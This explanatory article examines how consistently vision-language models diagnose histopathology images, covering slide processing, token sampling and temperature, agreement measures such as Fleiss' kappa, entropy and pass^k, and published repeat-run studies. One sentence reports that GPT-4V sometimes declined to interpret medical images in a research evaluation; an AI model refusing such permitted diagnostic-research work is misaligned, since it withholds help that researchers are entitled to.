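# How consistent are vision-language models in histopathology diagnosis?

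## What are these models, and why can their answers vary?

Histopathology is the diagnosis of disease by examining tissue under a microscope. A vision-language model is an artificial intelligence system that takes images and text as input, and most such models answer in generated text. A user can submit a picture of stained tissue with a question and get back the name of a tumour, a grade or a draft report. If the user submits the same picture and question again, the answer may differ. Most of these models choose each word, or piece of a word, by a weighted random draw, and some systems also randomly select which parts of the tissue the model receives. When two answers give conflicting diagnoses for the same tissue, at least one of them is wrong.

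### From biopsy to report

A diagnosis starts with a sample that a clinician takes in a biopsy or an operation. Laboratory staff then preserve the tissue in a solution such as formalin, embed it in paraffin wax, cut thin slices, put the slices on glass and stain them, according to MyPathologyReport's patient guide, *How to read a pathology report*. The National Cancer Institute's *Pathology Reports* explains that the wax makes the tissue solid enough to slice this thinly.

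The standard stain combines two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei purplish blue, and eosin turns most of what surrounds them pink. A pathologist usually begins at low magnification, which shows the layout of the tissue, such as whether glands keep their normal shape or whether a tumour has invaded neighbouring tissue. Many diagnoses also need high magnification, which shows details of individual cells, such as irregular nuclei and cell division.

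The findings go into a written report. For cancer, much of this is a checklist called a synoptic report, which Ge and Qiu (2026), in *One state, many questions*, describe as a series of questions with fixed sets of answers. The entries include the type of tumour, its grade, the presence of necrosis (dead tissue) and whether tumour cells have entered blood or lymph vessels. Some entries depend on others, such as the grade, which is derived from component scores. Because a diagnosis consists of several answers, a model could give the same tumour type every time but a different grade on every third attempt.

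### Slides, patches and what goes into the model

A scanner turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image, which can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, or ten billion in total (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *SlideChat*). Image encoders accept squares a few hundred pixels wide, so software cuts the image into patches (many papers call them tiles) and discards the blank glass. A common patch is 224 pixels wide. At the 20× magnification that Shaikovski, Casson and colleagues (2024) used in *PRISM*, each pixel is half a micrometre wide, so a patch spans about a tenth of a millimetre of tissue, perhaps ten cells side by side. Ge and Qiu cut 10,712 slides into patches 256 pixels wide and got a median of 14,185 patches per slide.

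One patient's case may also involve many slides. In *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue*, Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues (2026) describe the hierarchy in their training data, in which patients have cases, cases have specimens, each specimen yields blocks of embedded tissue, and each block yields slides. The pathologist's written findings apply to the specimen. An experiment that asks a model about a single patch therefore tests a much narrower judgement than the one a patient receives.

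The choice of patches is another source of variation, separate from language. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how slides are prepared for the latest version of MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models. The software picks one magnification at random (5×, 10× or 20×), cuts the tissue into patches 896 pixels wide, and keeps a random selection of at most 126. A slide with the median amount of tissue in Ge and Qiu's collection would fill roughly 1,160 patches at 20×, so the model would receive about a ninth of the tissue. At 5×, the same tissue fits into about 70 patches, so the model receives all of it. Two runs on one slide can therefore use different tissue at different magnifications, and a small focus of cancer may be in one sample and missing from the other. A laboratory can prevent this by saving and reusing the selection. The developers ran each test item once,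 so their scores do not show how much the sampling matters.

### How an image becomes text

*A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces PathChat, an assistant with a typical three-part design. A vision encoder converts the image into lists of numbers that summarise its visual features. A projector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for tokens, the units of text it works in, which are usually words or fragments of words. In PathChat, an image becomes 128 "image tokens", each a list of 5,120 numbers. The language model receives the image tokens and the question's tokens as a single sequence and predicts the answer one token at a time.

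PathChat takes regions that a person has selected, whereas SlideChat, developed by Chen and colleagues, takes the entire slide and therefore needs an additional component, a slide encoder. The patch encoder first processes each 224-pixel square separately. The slide encoder then combines information across all the squares, and the result passes to the projector and the language model.

In normal use, encoding the same pixels gives the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The random steps are choosing the patches before encoding and choosing the words after it.

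Contrastive models match images to descriptions instead of choosing words. Developers train them on pairs of images and captions so that the numbers representing an image are close to those for its own caption and far from those for other captions. To classify a new image, the user supplies a fixed list of descriptions and the software picks the closest. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists such descriptions, including "HE histopathology image of the colon" and "colon tissue on histopathology", with equivalents for the liver, the ovary and other organs. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) lists PLIP, CONCH, MUSK, TITAN and PRISM among the contrastive encoders in pathology. Such a model returns the same match each time if the image and the list are unchanged. Rewording the descriptions can change the match, and the model cannot return a diagnosis that is missing from the list.

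A model can be both contrastive and generative. Shaikovski and colleagues trained PRISM to match slides with reports and also to write the reports. Vorontsov and colleagues explain that users of its successor, PRISM2, can ask a yes/no or multiple-choice question and take the probability of each option directly, without having the model generate a free-text reply. This involves no random sampling, and users can set a threshold on the probability.

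### General, biomedical and pathology models

General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen-VL learn from text and images on every subject, and outsiders seldom know how much pathology that includes. *PathVLM-Eval* (Gilal, Zegour and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 60 open models, most of them general-purpose, on multiple-choice pathology questions. The best, Qwen2-VL-72B, averaged 64%. Those models are now old, but slides remain hard for current ones. Ge and Qiu gave four recent models from two companies a thumbnail of a breast cancer slide plus six patches. The models' accuracy on 189 report questions was 58 to 66%, below the 67% they would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

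The models handle single patches much better. Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-6-sol separated necrotic patches from others with an AUROC (the probability that a random necrotic patch gets a higher score than a random patch of another kind) of 0.97 and 0.91, respectively. The models lacked coverage of the slide. When the same researchers let them send questions to a separate pathology model that had processed patches from across the whole slide, accuracy rose to 78 or 79%. The general-purpose model chooses which questions to send by generating text, so the questions may also vary from one run to the next.

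Biomedical models are general models with added medical training. LLaVA-Med is the open model LLaVA with extra training on biomedical questions. MedGemma is built on Google's Gemma 3 and trained on additional data from radiology, dermatology, pathology and health records.

Pathology-specific models get most of their visual training from tissue images. PathChat and Patho-R1 answer questions about selected regions, SlideChat answers questions about whole slides, and PRISM drafts reports and matches slides to descriptions. The extra training can make a large difference to accuracy. Lu and colleagues tested models on 105 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. From the image alone, PathChat answered 78.1% correctly, compared with about 26% for LLaVA 1.5 and 14% for LLaVA-Med. LLaVA-Med is a biomedical model and LLaVA 1.5 is a general one, so broad medical training did not guarantee skill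 with tissue. The same team also tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, which sometimes declined to interpret medical images. They resubmitted those queries up to two more times, which could help only if the same query can get a different response.

*PathReasoner-R1* (2026) also divides models across these groups into reasoning models, such as Patho-R1 and the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL, and models without that ability, such as MedGemma, LLaVA-Med and SlideChat. A reasoning model generates intermediate analysis before its answer, which adds many more tokens and therefore many more points at which two runs can diverge. The final diagnoses do not necessarily differ more, since different lines of reasoning can lead to the same diagnosis.

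### How the model picks its words

Yurdem, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Level Uncertainty Quantification in Vision-Language Models for Histopathology Image Analysis*, write the process out step by step. From the image, the question and whatever text it has generated so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. (PRISM's language model has 42,384 of them.) A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

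pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …]

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It stops when it draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

In a simplified example where each possible diagnosis is a single token, a model given a patch of breast tissue assigns a logit of 2 to invasive carcinoma, 1 to carcinoma in situ (which has not yet spread out of the duct) and 0 to a benign change. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, and the same calculation then gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

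The chance that two independent draws give the same diagnosis is the sum of the chances that both are invasive, both are in situ, or both are benign. At temperature 1 that sum is 51%, so a user who asks twice would get conflicting diagnoses about half the time, even though the most likely diagnosis is almost three times as likely as the next. At temperature 0.5 the chance of agreement is 77%.

Nucleus sampling also changes the odds by removing unlikely tokens before the draw. The software keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities reach a set total, then rescales those probabilities. Yurdem and colleagues set the total at 0.9. In the example, the first two diagnoses reach 0.91 at temperature 1, so the benign reading can never appear. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens. Greedy decoding skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. Temperature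 0 would require the formula to divide by zero, so software uses greedy decoding at that setting.

| Setting | Invasive | In situ | Benign | Two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 51% |
| Temperature 1, nucleus 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 61% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 77% |
| Temperature 0.5, nucleus 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 79% |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

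The 100% in the last row holds in theory; on real systems some variation can survive even at temperature 0.

Invasive carcinoma ranks first in every row, whatever the setting. If the correct diagnosis is carcinoma in situ, lowering the temperature therefore makes the model give the wrong answer more consistently. The correct answer appears in 24% of draws at temperature 1 and in none under greedy decoding. The gap between the logits affects consistency as much as the temperature does. With logits of 5, 1 and 0, two draws at temperature 1 would agree 95% of the time.

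Real answers are dozens or hundreds of tokens long, and each sampled token changes the probabilities of later tokens. One early token can determine whether a sentence about a carcinoma continues with "invasive" or "in situ". Many other differences are harmless, such as "consistent with" in one run and "suggestive of" in the next, so two answers may share few words and still contain the same diagnosis.

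Published evaluations use different sampling settings. Google's team tested MedGemma 1.5 at temperature 0 but left most competing models at their default temperature and top-k, and warned that other choices might change the results. The same table may therefore compare accuracy figures produced with and without random sampling.

### Repeatability, accuracy and three other properties

Repeatability is agreement between answers when the image, prompt, model and settings stay the same. Wording stability is agreement between answers when someone rephrases the question without changing its meaning. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Grounding means the answer depends on what the image shows.

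A model can do well on some of these measures and badly on others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers "invasive carcinoma" for every breast image, with a stated confidence of 95%. A laboratory gives it 20 images of benign tissue and submits each one 50 times. All 1,000 answers are identical and wrong. Rephrasing the question doesn't change the answer, so wording stability is also perfect. Calibration is terrible because the model states 95% confidence but is never right. It also has no grounding, since it would give the same answer for a plain grey square. If the laboratory replaces the benign images with 20 images of invasive carcinoma, accuracy rises to 100% and the stated confidence becomes slightly too low, even though the model is the same and its answers still don't depend on the tissue.

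Real models show milder versions of this. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, reworded multiple-choice questions about slides for four models and found no measurable change in accuracy, although between 8 and 23% of the individual answers changed. Accuracy held steady because answers that became wrong were offset by others that became right. In another of their tests, SlideChat answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it, so its accuracy was respectable but showed almost no sign of grounding. Developers have examined calibration least, and none of the 51 pathology systems that Zhang and colleagues catalogued in a companion review reports calibrated confidence.

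## How is the consistency of answers measured?

Some measures of consistency compare only the final diagnoses, some also take account of whether each diagnosis is correct, and others compare the full text of the answers or the model's internal scores. Suppose a laboratory gives a model the same colon biopsy image ten times, with the same question and settings. Seven answers are the correct diagnosis, adenocarcinoma (a cancer of gland-forming cells). Two are high-grade dysplasia (cells that look severely abnormal but have not invaded deeper tissue), and one is a hyperplastic polyp (a benign growth). Depending on the measure, these ten answers can score anywhere from 0 to 0.99.

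### Agreement between final diagnoses

Complete agreement is the share of items for which every repeated answer is the same. The colon biopsy scores 0 because its ten answers are not all the same. The measure depends heavily on the number of repeats, so a score means little unless that number is reported. If answers are drawn at random from the biopsy's ten, two match 49% of the time, three all match 29% of the time, and five all match only 8% of the time.

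Modal agreement is the share of answers that match the most frequent one, which is 7 out of 10, or 0.70, in the colon case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term differently in *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*. They ran each request three times and counted modal agreement whenever at least two of the three results matched. Three answers drawn from the colon case would pass that test 88% of the time. On a yes/no question, at least two of three answers must match, so the figure would always be 100%.

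Pairwise agreement is the share of all possible pairs of answers that match. If nⱼ is the number of answers that give diagnosis j, and n is the total number of answers, then

pairwise agreement = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Ten answers form 45 pairs. The seven adenocarcinoma answers form 21 matching pairs and the two dysplasia answers form one, so pairwise agreement is 22/45, or 0.49. Adding the squared shares of each answer (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) gives 0.54, which is too high because it also counts each answer as matching itself. This method is exact only when the true probabilities are known, as in the earlier example with breast tissue.

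Entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the possible diagnoses. If pⱼ is the share of answers that give diagnosis j,

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

For the colon case, the three terms are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.33, which add up to about 1.16 bits. Entropy is 0 when all the answers are the same, and for ten answers it reaches its maximum of 3.32 bits when all ten differ. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give 0.80 instead of 1.16. Unlike modal agreement, entropy depends on how the minority answers are divided. If the three minority answers were all the same diagnosis, entropy would be 0.88 bits, and if they were three different ones, it would be 1.36. Modal agreement would be 0.70 in both cases.

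The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes between two conditions that should give the same answer, such as two phrasings of one question. It needs a baseline because answers can change even when the question doesn't. Two runs of the unchanged question on the colon biopsy would differ 51% of the time, so if a rephrased question changed the answer in half of such cases, the new wording might have had no effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by using greedy decoding or by also measuring the flip rate for the unchanged question. Accuracy can't replace the flip rate, because changes from right to wrong can cancel out changes from wrong to right, as they did for the reworded slide questions, and a change from one wrong diagnosis to another doesn't affect accuracy.

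In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) used a related measure for questions about everyday photographs. They recorded a model's answer to the original question, then had a smaller model write new questions that should lead to the same answer. Consistency was the share of new questions that produced the original answer. Khan and Fu note that many of the new questions were not true rephrasings, so some of the changed answers were reasonable. The result also depends on which answer came first. In the colon case, six of the other nine answers match if the first is adenocarcinoma, but none match if the first is the hyperplastic polyp.

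### Correcting for chance, and the kappa paradox

If nearly all the answers in a dataset are the same, two runs will usually match even if the model pays no attention to the individual case. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. Statisticians developed it for panels of human raters, and repeated runs of a model can take the raters' place. The formula is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the pairwise agreement averaged over all items. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each category's share of all answers in the dataset and adding the squares. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Kappa is calculated across a set of cases, so it isn't useful for the single colon biopsy.

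Kappa can be close to zero even when raw agreement is high. This happened in the ultrasound study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, which graded the quality of reports, not diagnoses. GPT-4 reorganised each of 215 written ultrasound reports on masses around the ovaries three times, and each result received one of three grades, from fully structured to unstructured or erroneous. All three grades were identical for 84.2% of the reports, yet kappa was −0.005.

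A simplified example shows how this can happen. The three grades matched for 181 reports (84.2%) and did not all match for the other 34. Suppose the 181 reports were graded "structured" all three times, and the other 34 were graded "structured" twice and lower once. Then 34 of the 645 grades, or 5.3%, are lower. Two grades drawn at random from the whole set would match 90.0% of the time, but two grades of the same report match 89.5% of the time on average, so kappa is about −0.06. The published figure differs a little because the real grades were not distributed in exactly this way and the researchers used a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement of two grades more heavily than a disagreement of one.

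Raw agreement and kappa are both informative. GPT-4 nearly always produced a well-structured report, so a user could expect the same grade next time. But a lower grade on one run gave almost no indication that another run on the same report would also receive one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that raw agreement is the more useful figure here, and they are right if the question is whether the output will change. Raw agreement alone, however, does not show whether a model can tell cases apart. The imaginary model that answers "invasive carcinoma" for every image has 100% agreement, but its kappa is undefined because Pₑ is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

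Some categories in pathology are much more common than others, which can make kappa low even when observed agreement is high. In the scenarios in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this effect becomes noticeable once one category makes up more than about 60% of cases. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a scenario in which the raters agree on only one of two categories, and kappa falls below zero despite high observed agreement.

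In both papers, an alternative to kappa called Gwet's AC1 stays closer to the observed agreement. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance differently. With two categories, its chance term is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers in one of them. In the simplified ultrasound calculation, this term is 0.10, compared with 0.90 for kappa, and AC1 is 0.88. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so the usual labels for kappa, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, don't apply to AC1. A high AC1 also doesn't show that a model can tell cases apart. The clearest report gives raw agreement, kappa and the share of answers in each category together.

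### Being right once and being right every time

None of these measures takes correctness into account. If the colon biopsy were really a hyperplastic polyp, modal agreement would still be 0.70 and entropy would still be 1.16 bits, but nine of the ten answers would be wrong. Two measures from the testing of AI programmers and agents combine repetition with correctness. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are. *τ-bench* (2024), which proposed pass^k, gives estimators for both. If a model gives n answers, of which c are correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, then

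pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The ten colon answers form 120 possible sets of three. Only one set contains no correct answer, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.99. In 35 sets, all three answers are correct, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.29.

Pass@k makes sense for computer code because a programmer can test several attempts and keep the one that works. A laboratory has no such test for a biopsy. If three runs give adenocarcinoma, adenocarcinoma and hyperplastic polyp, someone still has to make the diagnosis to know which is right. Pass^k is much closer to what a laboratory needs, but it can't distinguish an unstable model from one that gives the same wrong answer every time, because a model scores 0 on a case if it never gets it right three times in a row.

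Cubing the observed accuracy overestimates pass^3 on average. With 7 correct answers in ten runs, cubing gives 0.34, while counting sets of three separate runs gives 0.29. The cube would be right if the model's true accuracy on this biopsy were known to be 0.7, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of it, and cubing exaggerates overestimates more than underestimates. For example, two experiments with 5 and 9 correct answers average 7, but the cubes of 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.43 rather than 0.34. Counting sets removes this bias. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) makes the corresponding point about pass@k, for which the shortcut gives values that are too low. The gap shrinks with more runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used 20 trials per task, and with 14 correct out of 20 the unbiased estimate of pass^3 is 0.32.

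Researchers should calculate pass^k for each item and then average the results, because overall accuracy doesn't show how successes are distributed across items. In *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) tested models three times on each of 161 tasks with scientific images such as gels, cell counts and flow cytometry plots. The highest mean accuracy was 26.5%. If every attempt at every task had that chance of success, the model would get 60% of tasks right at least once (pass@3) and 2% right all three times (pass^3). But the best pass@3 was around 40%, and pass^3 stayed below 17%. The models got some tasks right fairly reliably and almost always failed on others.

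With k = 1, both measures equal ordinary accuracy, which gives no information about repeatability. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting only this number, often from a single run.

Circular evaluation applies a similar all-or-nothing rule to multiple-choice questions. *MMBench* (2023) introduced it because models tended to favour certain option letters and because random guessing scores 25% on four-option questions. The tester shifts the options by one place, asks again, and continues until the correct answer has appeared in every position. The model gets credit only if it is right every time. Random guessing would earn credit on about 0.4% of four-option questions. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to pathology questions with ten options, so each question takes up to ten runs.

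*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes this "hard" version from a "soft" one, which counts each rotation of the options as a separate question. Soft scores can exceed ordinary accuracy because questions with more options are repeated more often, and some of those questions are easy. In that paper's tests, ordinary and hard circular scoring ranked the models in broadly the same order. An ordinary test may therefore be enough to pick the better of two models, but it doesn't show how often either would keep its answer when the options are rotated.

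Circular evaluation changes the prompt by rotating the answer options, so it tests whether answers stay the same when the order changes, not whether they repeat when the prompt is identical. If the model also samples its answers at random, the score mixes the two. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each run, whatever the order of the options, would get all ten rotations right only 35% of the time. Greedy decoding largely removes this problem. Otherwise, the tester can ask the question ten times with the options in their original order and compare the results.

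### Which differences count?

All the figures for the colon biopsy treat the three diagnoses as equally different from one another. Adenocarcinoma and high-grade dysplasia are both neoplastic, meaning the tissue contains an abnormal growth that is cancer or could become cancer. If the laboratory only wants to know whether the biopsy is neoplastic, it can count these two diagnoses as the same answer, and nine of the ten answers then match.

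| Measure | Three separate diagnoses | Neoplastic or not |
|---|---|---|
| Modal agreement | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Entropy | 1.16 bits | 0.47 bits |
| pass@3 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| pass^3 | 0.29 | 0.70 |

The model's answers are the same in both columns. Merging dysplasia with invasive cancer may be reasonable for a system that decides which slides a pathologist sees first. It would be a mistake for a system that helps plan treatment, because doctors can often remove dysplasia through an endoscope, whereas an invasive cancer may require removing part of the bowel. Researchers need to choose the grouping before they see the answers, or they could pick whichever one makes the model look more stable.

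Some measures give partial credit for answers that are close. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give half a point for a wrong diagnosis from the right family of diseases. For ordered categories such as tumour grades, a quadratically weighted kappa counts a disagreement of two grades four times as heavily as a disagreement of one. *Measuring agreement among several raters* extends Fleiss' kappa to hierarchical categories, which would suit diagnoses that share a broad class but differ in subtype. Each method depends on someone's judgement of how serious each difference is.

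### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

When the answers are sentences, researchers have to decide which of them give the same diagnosis. A pathologist can read and sort them, but that is slow for thousands of answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues automated the sorting in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to group answers that entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities the tested model assigned to the answers in it. A simpler version weights each group by its number of answers, so it works even when a company does not disclose the probabilities.

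If the software groups the colon answers correctly, the simpler version gives the same 1.16 bits as before. Without grouping, ten differently worded answers would have the maximum entropy of 3.32 bits, even if all ten meant adenocarcinoma. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) sample 20 answers for radiology questions and also group the open-ended ones by meaning before they calculate the model's confidence.

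The method can group answers too finely. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as a year and sometimes as an exact day, and the software treated these as different answers. Pathology has many similar cases. "Moderately differentiated adenocarcinoma" entails "adenocarcinoma", but not the reverse. If three of the seven correct colon answers included the grade, the method would separate them from the other four, and entropy would rise from 1.16 to 1.85 bits with no change in the underlying diagnosis. Whether the missing grade matters depends on how the answer will be used.

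Measuring consistency in long reports takes another step, because two reports can agree on the type of tumour but disagree on whether the tumour has invaded a blood vessel. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into separate factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. A synoptic pathology report makes this easier because it is already divided into separate questions. Semantic entropy can't detect a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

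### Spread of embeddings

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar content should have embeddings that are close together. Catak, Kuzlu and Patrick (2024) made an early attempt to measure consistency with embeddings in *Improving Medical Diagnostics with Vision-Language Models*. They had the model LLM-CXR write 30 reports for each chest X-ray and converted each report into an embedding with BERT, an older language model. They then reduced the embeddings to points on a two-dimensional map and used a clustering algorithm to find groups of at least three nearby points. They drew the smallest convex outline (the convex hull) around each group and added up the areas. A larger total was supposed to mean more uncertainty. The mean area rose from 0.0001 at a temperature of 0.001 to 0.12 at 0.25 and 0.31 at 1.

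The method tracks temperature, but it can miss the disagreements that matter most because its formula adds up the areas within groups and doesn't include the distance between them. If 15 identical reports described a healthy lung and 15 identical reports described pneumonia, each group would collapse to a single point and the total area would be zero. The formula also leaves out isolated points. In the colon case, the seven adenocarcinoma answers could form one point and the algorithm could discard the other three as noise, which would again give an area of zero. Catak and colleagues found areas of zero for some images at every temperature and took them as a sign of confidence, but reports too scattered to form any group would also give zero.

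More generally, the similarity between two answers' embeddings may not reflect whether their diagnoses agree. A long description that ends in "benign" and the same description ending in "malignant" share almost all their words, so their embeddings may be very close. The embeddings of two accurate descriptions of the same cancer may be further apart if the descriptions differ in style.

### Comparing logits

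Researchers with access to a model's internal scores can compare the logits from two runs. If z and z′ are the lists of logits at one position in the text, and P and Q are the corresponding probabilities, the usual measures are

cosine similarity = (z · z′) / (|z| |z′|)

KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵥ log(Pᵥ / Qᵥ)

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The sums run over every token v in the vocabulary. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical, has no upper limit, and depends on the order of the two runs. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in either order and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Yurdem and colleagues applied these measures to tissue images. They cut the runs to the length of the shortest, compared them position by position and averaged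 the results. Thirty runs give 435 pairs.

The breast example from earlier shows why cosine similarity is hard to interpret. The logits were 2 for invasive carcinoma, 1 for carcinoma in situ and 0 for a benign change. If another run had logits of 1, 2 and 0, the top two diagnoses would swap places, and cosine similarity would be 0.80. If the logits were instead 12, 11 and 10, the probabilities would be the same as in the original run, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Cosine similarity would be 0.82, almost the same as for the swap. The two divergences avoid this problem because they use probabilities.

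Changes in phrasing affect all three measures. If one run begins "Consistent with adenocarcinoma" and another "Findings consistent with adenocarcinoma", the extra word shifts every later word by one position. The comparison then pairs the logits for one word with those for a different word, so the runs look unstable even though the diagnosis is the same.

The opposite error, scoring answers with different diagnoses as consistent, is more serious. Suppose two 100-token answers differ only in one word, "benign" or "malignant". Even if the JS divergence reached its maximum at one position and were zero everywhere else, the average would be 0.007. Cutting the runs to the same length can also remove the diagnosis if it comes at the end of a long answer and another run stops earlier.

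Two runs with the same text up to the diagnosis have identical logits at that point, but random sampling can still pick "benign" in one and "malignant" in the other. In the breast example, where the whole answer is a single token, any two runs have a cosine similarity of 1 and a divergence of 0, even though two runs at temperature 1 give conflicting diagnoses about half the time.

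## Does a model give the same diagnosis when asked the same question again?

In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s diagnostic potential for pathology images*, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran an early repeat test of GPT-4 on tissue images. They gave it 44 images from 16 organs and 100 images of colorectal biopsies in January 2024, then repeated the test with the same prompts in July.

GPT-4 had to classify 60 of the biopsies as hyperplastic polyps, sessile serrated adenomas or tubular adenomas, the last two of which can turn into cancer. Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of answers, was 0.204 between the two dates. The published sensitivities and specificities imply that GPT-4 gave the same answer both times for 28 of the 60 polyps, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Kappa was higher for naming the organ (0.315) and for telling high-grade dysplasia from adenocarcinoma (0.375).

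Ding and colleagues report agreement only for whole tasks, but they give accuracy for each type of lesion. GPT-4 recognised 9 of 20 tubular adenomas in January and 14 in July. It recognised 7 of 20 serrated adenomas both times, while its score for hyperplastic polyps went from 8 of 20 to 7. Overall, it got 40% of the polyps right in January and 47% in July, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

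OpenAI updated GPT-4 between the two dates, so this was not a strict test of repeatability. With one run on each date, nobody can separate the effect of the update from that of random sampling. The same team compared microscope photographs with scanned images of the same areas of tissue, and GPT-4's conclusions differed for only 2 of 40. This hints that the update caused much of the six-month change, although those 40 images may have been easier.

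GPT-4 is several generations old, and researchers have since run repeat tests on GPT-4o and o3, and in 2026 on ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, several Claude models and MedGemma. No repeat-run figures in histology appear to have been published for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-6-sol, which Ge and Qiu tested on breast cancer slides.

### Five runs on the same breast images

The clearest recent evidence is in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* (2026). In March 2026, researchers gave six general-purpose models 58 H&E images of breast tissue, 26 malignant and 32 benign. They submitted each image to each model five times with the same prompt, using a new browser session each time and the website's default settings. The models had to answer "malignant" or "benign".

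Consistency varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on only 2 of the 58 images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97, and 99.3% of its answers were correct. ChatGPT 5.3 had a kappa of 0.77 and an accuracy of 83.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, gave at least one conflicting answer on 50 of the 58 images, and its kappa was 0.007. Answering "malignant" at random one time in three, regardless of the image, would produce almost exactly that number of conflicts. Taking the most common of Haiku's five answers for each image gave 55% accuracy, the same as calling every image benign.

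Grok 4.2 also had a kappa close to zero (−0.025), but for the opposite reason. It called almost every image malignant, so its answers hardly varied. The published figures are consistent with, for example, 283 "malignant" answers and 7 "benign" ones, with each "benign" answer on a different image, so that 51 of the 58 images would have received five identical answers. This is the kappa paradox again, and a reader who saw only the two kappas would wrongly conclude that Haiku and Grok behaved alike.

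Gemini's result shows that a general-purpose model can give almost perfectly consistent diagnoses with random sampling switched on, but this may not hold for a laboratory's own cases. The images have been public since 2008, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had been trained on them. If Gemini had memorised some of the answers, its accuracy and repeatability would both be higher here than on new tissue. The task was also simpler than most diagnoses because it had only two possible answers.

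### When the model has to name the disease

In *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis* (2025), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues set a much harder task. In May 2025 they gave 459 cases of mouth and jaw disease from two textbooks to GPT-4o and to o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. Each case had two to five H&E images at different magnifications, and the model had to name a single diagnosis in its own words. Both models ran at the default temperature of 1.

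The researchers entered 92 of the cases twice into each model, and a specialist pathologist judged whether the two diagnoses matched. GPT-4o gave the same diagnosis for 53 cases (57.6%, 95% CI 47 to 67%) and o3 for 37 (40.2%, 95% CI 31 to 50%). The confidence intervals are wide because there were so few cases.

Claude Haiku's five runs on the breast images imply that any two runs matched about 56% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 57.6%. But the breast question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would produce roughly the same agreement. GPT-4o had hundreds of possible diagnoses, and two random guesses would almost never match, so its 57.6% means the images strongly influenced its answers.

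GPT-4o was more repeatable than o3 but less accurate. Across all 459 cases, GPT-4o was right 18.7% of the time and o3 31.6%. If GPT-4o was about as accurate on the repeated cases, it was right both times in at most 19% of them, so it must have given the same wrong diagnosis twice in at least 39%. Under the same assumption, the minimum for o3 is 9%.

o3 generates a long analysis before it answers (98 seconds on average), which may explain its lower repeatability. But o3 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the analysis was the cause.

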